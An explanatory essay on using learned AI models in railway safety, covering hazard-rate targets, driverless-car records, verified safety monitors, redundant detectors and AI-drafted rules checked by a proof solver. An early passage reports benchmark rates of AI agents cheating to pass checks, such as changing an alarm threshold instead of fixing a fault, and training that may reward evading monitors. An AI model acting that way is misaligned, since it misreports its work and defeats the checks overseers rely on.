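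CISA and its partners tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur, the same comparison that gave the figure of 360 unnecessary stops for every obstacle. Their advice on human oversight is less convincing. They want a person involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, but they also warn that people who rely on AI lose manual skills and that false alarms distract them. Experiments on monitoring suggest that these problems are serious, and involving a person does not solve them. The guidance is voluntary and contains no failure rates, so it is better evidence of what security agencies consider prudent than of how often language models fail.

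In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat, for example by finding a way to pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, had rates of 4.1%. The highest rate in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

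These results come from test scenarios and are not failure rates in service. To convert 0.8% to a rate per hour, an engineer would need to know how often a deployed model has a similar opportunity to cheat. It would cheat about once every 12 days if it had ten opportunities a day, but about once in 125 years if it had one a year. Gray Swan believes that agents have such opportunities many times a day. The result also depends heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on a different benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

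Cheating can also weaken the test evidence in a safety case. A relay that passes a test has shown that it can do its job, at least on that occasion, but a model's pass is weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for passing checks by any available route. If an operator asks an AI agent to clear an alarm and it changes the alarm's threshold instead of dealing with the fault, a test that checks only whether the alarm has stopped will count that as a success. Mantas Mazeika, who helped write the second benchmark, told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently reward models for evading monitors.

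People do this too. The crew at Wootton Bassett got rid of an unwanted brake application by switching off the warning system.

### People are probabilistic too

Most of the objections to a learned obstacle detector also apply to a train driver. Nobody has written a complete list of what a driver must recognise. An examiner can't inspect the driver's brain for a missing rule, and a driving test covers very few of the things that could be on the track. Railways trust drivers because of their training, their test results and a long record of service. All of this is statistical evidence, so such evidence can sometimes justify a safety role.

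Despite this similarity, trains that run the same model all share its weaknesses, whereas drivers' weaknesses vary from person to person. A driver who has never seen part of a crane on the line still knows that it is heavy and solid. Drivers can also report what confused them, so that the railway can move a badly placed signal. Training on a much wider range of pictures might give a model more of that general knowledge, but all the trains would still share the same weaknesses.

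For some jobs, no rule-based machine is available. On an open line, a railway can use a driver, a learned detector, both, or neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver spots 80% of obstacles in time and a detector independently picks up 90%. Together they miss 2%, compared with 20% for the driver alone. A railway that rejected this detector because it couldn't meet 10⁻⁹ per hour would give up most of the available benefit. The real benefit would be smaller if fog impaired both, or if drivers came to rely on the detector and stopped looking.

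### Better than a driver, or 10⁻⁹ per hour?

The best evidence for giving learned models a safety role comes from driverless cars. Waymo's cars, which depend on learned models to recognise their surroundings, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

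A difference that large over so many miles is very unlikely to be chance. If comparable human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure), they would have had 540 over the same distance, and Waymo about 97, give or take 20. Whether the drivers are comparable is less certain, because the company did the analysis and had to choose which human drivers, roads and crash reports to use. But those choices would have to be badly wrong to account for most of an 82% difference.

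The record is much less informative about deaths. American drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if there had been no deaths in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate.

It is even further from the standard for an interlocking. At an average of 15 mph (another invented figure), 270 million miles take 18 million hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 45 billion miles. With the same invented figures, human drivers have 3 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes per hour and Waymo has about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Waymo's lower rate matters greatly to the people who would have been hurt, but it is still more than 5,000 times the interlocking standard of 10⁻⁹.

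Waymo's rate includes every injury crash, even those that other drivers caused, while the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to one kind of equipment failure that could kill many people. The standards behind these numbers also differ. The "better than a driver" standard compares the total harm with what would otherwise have happened, whereas a tolerable hazard rate limits how often one particular danger may arise, whatever the alternative is.

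Lee and colleagues observe that AI developers often argue by comparison with people or older systems that nobody formally certified, and they consider this a weaker form of reasoning. Railway engineers have also used comparison. In France, for example, they judge a new system against the existing one. The comparison sets a higher standard on railways because the existing system is much safer than a road.

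An average can also hide a weakness in one situation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to operate in cities, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

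Because these events caused no injuries, they hardly affect the 82% figure, but they show why regulators can't rely on it alone. Several cars made a similar mistake in a similar place, as one would expect from systematic failures in cars with the same software. When a human driver enters a closed road, we learn little about what other drivers will do. California responded by restricting the conditions in which the cars could operate, which dealt with the known problem while keeping the benefit on city streets.

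A railway could test the obstacle detector for human parity by staging obstacles on a closed line and measuring how often drivers and the detector miss them. If drivers missed 5% and the detector 2%, about 600 trials of each would usually show the difference, compared with the 300,000 needed for 10⁻⁹. Drivers who knew about the trial would probably do better than usual, and the trial would again include only obstacles that somebody had thought of.

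A good result would reasonably justify letting the detector take over lookout from the driver, with separately verified equipment still enforcing signals and speed limits. It would not justify using a learned model for the interlocking, where a rule-based machine already does the job far better than any person.

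## Designs that limit what a learned model can do

When a train uses a learned detector to watch the track ahead, engineers can only test the detector, but they can verify the separate equipment that enforces signals and speed limits. In the general form of this design, a learned model proposes an action, and a safety monitor, a simple component that engineers have verified separately, checks the action against a safe limit. If the action fails the check, a fallback such as the emergency brake takes over. Auto GCAS has much the same structure, with a fighter pilot in place of the model.

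### One second on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) starts from a design of this kind for driverless freight trains on open lines. An interlocking sets the routes, and the train receives its movement authority by radio. Conventional software decides when to brake, and engineers can certify it under existing railway standards. Learned models handle only perception, such as spotting obstacles in camera images. The interlocking keeps other trains off the route, so the detector only has to look for things like people, cars and fallen trees.

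Suppose such a train is running at 95 km/h (26.4 m/s) and has authority to run another 3 km. The detector reports an object on the track 500 m ahead, so the monitor takes 500 m as the distance available. The driving software, which could itself be a learned model trained to save energy, proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The monitor works out what would happen if it allowed this for one second and then had to brake. The train would be doing 26.9 m/s with 473 m left. With a 2-second delay and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², it would need:

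> 26.9 × 2 + 26.9² / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 506 m

That is more than 30 m too far, so the monitor rejects the proposal and applies the brakes. Braking immediately takes 488 m, so the train stops 12 m short of the object. The monitor's check doesn't depend on why the driving software made such a poor proposal.

Engineers can prove that the monitor works with the same kind of argument they used for the software on Paris metro line 14. The invariant is that the train can still stop in the distance available. The monitor allows only proposals that preserve this invariant for another second, and otherwise it brakes, which also preserves it. If the invariant holds at the start, and as long as the distance available doesn't suddenly shrink and the brakes perform as assumed, it continues to hold whatever the driving software proposes, so nobody has to look inside the learned model.

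A German project called AutomatedTrain has tried a similar division on real trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to digitalise the German railway, describes its use on empty trains running to and from sidings at up to 40 km/h. ETCS supervises these trains, so the detector doesn't have to prevent collisions between them. The low speed also helps, because a train at 40 km/h with the brakes in the example stops in about 100 m. At that distance, the wide-angle camera in the previous section would show a person about 19 pixels across instead of two. Global Railway Review reports that Siemens Mobility successfully demonstrated the technology with one of its trains, and that the project laid groundwork for "future approval processes", so approval was still to come.

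### What a monitor can judge for itself

The freight train's monitor got the speed and the movement authority from conventional equipment, but it got the figure of 500 m from the learned detector. If the detector had missed the object, the monitor would have treated 3 km of track as clear and allowed the train to accelerate. The proof would still have been correct, because it covers only obstacles that are reported to the monitor.

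A monitor works only if it can check safety without relying on the model it monitors. It can reject an excessive speed because it has its own speed sensor and braking formula, but it can't detect that the model missed a person on the track.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of two kinds of check on a task where the monitor does have some independent information. A learned model had to read signals from camera pictures as a simulated train moved through a yard. One check, called a safety shield, used a map of the signals. It stopped the train if the map showed a signal nearby and the model found none, and it ignored any signal the model reported where the map had none.

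The other check was certified control, which requires the model to supply evidence for each answer. Here the evidence was the part of the picture that contained the signal, and a conventional program searched it for the expected shapes. Rules that check a close-up of a signal are much easier to write than rules that find one in a whole landscape.

The researchers ran 500 simulations of each arrangement:

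| Checks in use | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Certified control | 63.2% |
| Safety shield | 82.8% |
| Both | 63.0% |

The train with no checks was perfectly safe because the model kept reporting stop signals that weren't there, so the train stopped at the first one and made almost no progress. Certified control removed all the false reports but also rejected many correct ones, which is why adding it to the shield made the train less safe. In some runs, the model correctly detected a signal that allowed the train to proceed, and the signal then changed to stop. The checking program wrongly rejected the new report, and the shield did not intervene because the model had already detected that signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from certified control, 80.4% of runs with the shield were safe, which is close enough to 82.8% that the difference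 could be due to chance.

A check can reduce safety if it can discard a warning. Designers can avoid this by letting a monitor add restrictions but never remove them, though they must then accept every false alarm.

Even 82.8% is far too low for a railway. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining danger to an imperfect model and missed signals. Their simulated journeys used video frames chosen to match the train's position, which is less realistic than a continuous run. Where ETCS sends the movement authority by radio, a train doesn't need to read signals with a camera, which is a better solution than any of these checks.

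A model's reports about obstacles are harder to check than its reports about signals. Signals stay in one place, so a map can show where the model should find one, but a person can step onto the line anywhere. A close-up can serve as evidence that a signal is there, but not that 500 m of track is empty. Designers could instead require evidence that both rails are visible without a gap as far as the stopping point. This check would probably detect a fallen tree, because it would block the view of the rails, but it might miss a child crouching between them.

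### Two detectors, or six

If no simple monitor can find the missed person, a second detector might. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and the train brakes if either reports one. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 0.01%. But suppose a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, because both have trouble with the same obstacles. The combined rate is then:

> 0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%

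That is about 11 times the figure for independent detectors. A third detector with the same weakness would still leave 0.1% undetected, as common-cause failures did for pairs of protective devices.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose six detectors, arranged in three pairs. One detector in each pair is a neural network, a common type of learned model, and the other can use conventional image processing. They assume that each misses 4% of obstacles, so that an independent pair misses 0.16%. The train brakes unless all three pairs agree that the line is clear. If an obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice a day, the hazard rate is:

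> 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The paper sets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because a freight train carries no passengers, and concludes that such a system could be certified today. A single pair would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) The large improvement from one pair to three comes entirely from assuming that the pairs are independent.

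To keep the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at two obstacles a day, the six detectors would have to be independent enough to fail together on no more than about 1.2 obstacles in a million. That is roughly 1 in 33,000 of the obstacles that any one detector misses. If all six shared 1% of their misses, the hazard rate would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a test for whether two detectors are independent. For each test picture, engineers find the pixels that most affected each detector's answer, then use a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. This is a sensible way to discover that two detectors are too alike, but passing the test is weak evidence that they will fail independently. One detector may recognise cars by their wheels and another by their windows, and both may still miss a man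 in dark clothes at dusk, because he is hard to see by any method. Ruling out such a small overlap in failures directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, as much work as testing the whole system.

The requirement is much looser if obstacles are rare. With one obstacle in 10,000 hours, as in the previous section's example, the six detectors could jointly miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and still meet the target. They could then share up to 2.5% of their misses. Fences and better level crossings may therefore strengthen this safety argument more than a fourth pair of detectors would. Extra detectors also cause more unnecessary stops. If each of the six raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would stop for one about every 17 hours.

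### What three networks shared in Berlin

*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (Jaß and Thomas, 2025) applies N-version programming to three neural networks of different designs. The networks mark the pixels belonging to the track ahead of the train, but do not detect obstacles. An obstacle detector needs the track's location to tell whether an object is in the way or safely beside the line.

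The researchers combined the three networks' answers by majority vote on each pixel and measured how well the result overlapped with the true track on 2,328 test pictures. The vote beat the best single network on 32% of the pictures and the middle one on almost 85%. It did slightly worse than the worst network on only 13 pictures. In one example, each network had marked a different patch of false track, and the vote removed all three.

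Choosing the most confident network worked less well. This method picked the best answer on 57% of the pictures and the worst on just over 10%. In a dark tunnel, one network found no track and reported a confidence of 100%, so the method chose it over two networks that had found part of the track. Jaß and Thomas got a more cautious measure by lowering the combined confidence whenever the networks disagreed. A train could slow down or stop when that figure fell too low.

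Voting clearly helped, but the results provide little evidence about whether the networks fail independently. All three networks learned from the same pictures and received the same camera image, so they differed only in their design. The test pictures were mostly simple scenes from videos of one Norwegian line, which had also supplied many of the training pictures. Average overlap is also a poor guide to danger, as Jaß and Thomas acknowledge, because a small error in the wrong place could matter more than a large one elsewhere. They did not demonstrate any safety integrity level, and they leave showing even a basic level for each network to future work.

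### How far safe.trAIn got

The German project safe.trAIn went further towards a complete safety case for a driverless regional train, which would have to detect people and heavy obstacles on an open line. In the talk *safe.trAIn*, Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) describes a design that combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. Some of its detectors use AI and others don't, and another program combines their results with a map and the train's position.

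The project's target was for the system to miss at most 1% of obstacles. It chose this figure so that the system would be as good overall as a driver, using the European rule that allows comparison with an existing system. The target is practical to test, because detecting all of 300 varied obstacles would give 95% confidence that the system meets it, if the obstacles were a fair sample. But with one obstacle every 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate allows a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the looser of the common European targets. According to the abstract of a talk by another Siemens engineer, this way of setting the target caused controversy (Safety Critical Systems Club, *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems*, 2025).

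To build the safety case, the project listed 22 ways in which using AI could undermine safety, such as wrongly labelled pictures, and looked for evidence that it had dealt with each one. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that it found suitable methods for many of them, but could not demonstrate success on four:

- simulated pictures may differ from real ones in ways that matter
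- the model may be unreliable in rare situations
- the model may be uncertain without anyone being able to tell
- conditions on the line may drift away from those in the training data.

These gaps are serious because they concern the unfamiliar obstacles that account for most of the danger. The first gap also weakens some of the project's other evidence, since TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, reports that the partners validated the system in a virtual test field. To address the second, the project developed a program that flags objects outside a stated list, and it picked out a shopping trolley. But that program also relies on learned models, so it is closer to another detector than to a verified monitor.

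No railway gained approval to run a train based on this work. The testing organisations TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD reviewed an example safety case that dealt mainly with the AI questions. *Safe.trAIn*, an account by Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in the project, calls this a "conceptual assessment". The work also contributed to a German specification for describing the conditions in which a railway AI system should operate. Neither the obstacle detection nor the evidence for it is mature enough yet for direct use in service.

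### Letting the model write and a proof check

Engineers can also use a learned model before the train runs, to write a rule, a program or a proof. They then check the result and leave the model out of the finished system, so its mistakes matter only if the check misses them.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a project of this kind at CLEARSY, the company that supplied the platform door controller for Paris line 1. ETCS depends on a lot of data about each line, including speed limits, slopes and the positions of beacons. A wrong number could let a train go too fast even if the software is correct. The engineers use Anthropic's language model Claude to turn requirements into rules in the mathematical language of the B method. A conventional solver then checks the data against each rule, and people review the rules.

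One rule requires any two beacons in the same group to be at least 5 m apart. In mathematical form, it covers every pair of beacons in a group on the same piece of track. If the data contain a pair 4 m apart, the solver reports the pair, and an engineer can look it up.

By the time of the paper, the project had 82 rules. The engineers judged that they could check 43 of 147 requirements from the ETCS specifications using the track data alone, and 22 of the rules came from those 43. The other 60 rules check for problems such as inconsistent data. The engineers tried the first 42 rules on a data set with deliberate errors. Seven rules failed, and each failure matched a deliberate error. Another 28 passed, and the other seven applied to nothing in the data. The solver reports such rules separately, so nobody can mistake them for rules that passed.

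This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many kinds of error the rules would miss. The full set of rules has not yet been run on the project's three realistic databases, and the results of the human review are still to come. The paper's main example of a caught mistake is also mild. Claude wrote a test scenario in the correct format, but it could not be loaded into a railway simulator because it lacked the required check codes. This shows that the check worked, but perhaps not that it would catch a subtler error.

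#### Why an unreliable author can be good enough

Suppose a language model writes proofs and 99 out of 100 are wrong. A sound proof checker, meaning one that never accepts an invalid proof, rejects all 99. The wrong proofs waste some computing time, but the hundredth is as good as a careful mathematician's. The model's error rate therefore has no effect on whether an accepted proof is valid. An obstacle detector on a train can't work this way, because nothing on board can check its answer before the train reaches the obstacle.

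Soundness is realistic because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a short list of logical rules, so it can be small enough for people to examine closely. It must also list every assumption the proof uses, or the proof's author could assume the difficult part unnoticed.

The specification must also be right. The CLEARSY solver stores distances in centimetres, so the beacon rule must use 500 to mean 5 metres. If Claude wrote 5, the solver would accept beacons 5 cm apart and correctly report that the data satisfied the rule. Lecomte and Germain mention that early drafts of the distance rules contained values in the wrong units, and warn that a wrong rule lets errors through. A useless program, such as an interlocking that never sets a route, may also satisfy an incomplete specification, and an author that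 works hard to pass the check may be more likely to find one. People should therefore write or carefully review the specification, and the model should have no way to change it.

AI may also make proofs easier to write. Language models have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, and Lecomte and Germain say that CLEARSY also uses AI to help with B proofs.

Proving railway software is expensive in large part because there are so many proofs, and engineers on B projects have had to complete more than a thousand by hand. If AI can do most of that work, railways could afford to prove more of their software and to repeat the proofs whenever the software changes. But a train controller's specification is long and partly new, so a larger share of the effort will probably go into checking that the specification describes what the railway needs.

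### Proving things about a small network

Engineers can sometimes also prove properties of the learned model itself. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that advises which way to turn. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling a few megabytes, to imitate the table.

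Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers can therefore write requirements in terms of distances and angles, which they can't do for a detector whose inputs are pixels.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a program called Reluplex that could check such requirements for every possible input in a stated range. Each network contains 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. That gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one, but within any one combination the network is a set of linear equations. Reluplex rules out large groups of combinations at once. One requirement was that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network must never advise that no turn is needed.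 The researchers proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on. Some other requirements failed on some networks, and a few checks ran out of time.

The proofs covered only single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied what happens when a drone follows the networks' advice from one moment to the next. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an immediate response and another aircraft that flies straight ahead. Even so, they found cases in which the two aircraft collided. The earlier proofs were correct, but nobody had proved that following the networks' advice would prevent collisions.

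Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the networks with part of the original table. For each region of inputs, engineers try to prove that a network's advice always agrees with the table. The aircraft uses the network where they succeed and the table everywhere else. The networks then add no new mistakes, although any mistake in the table remains.
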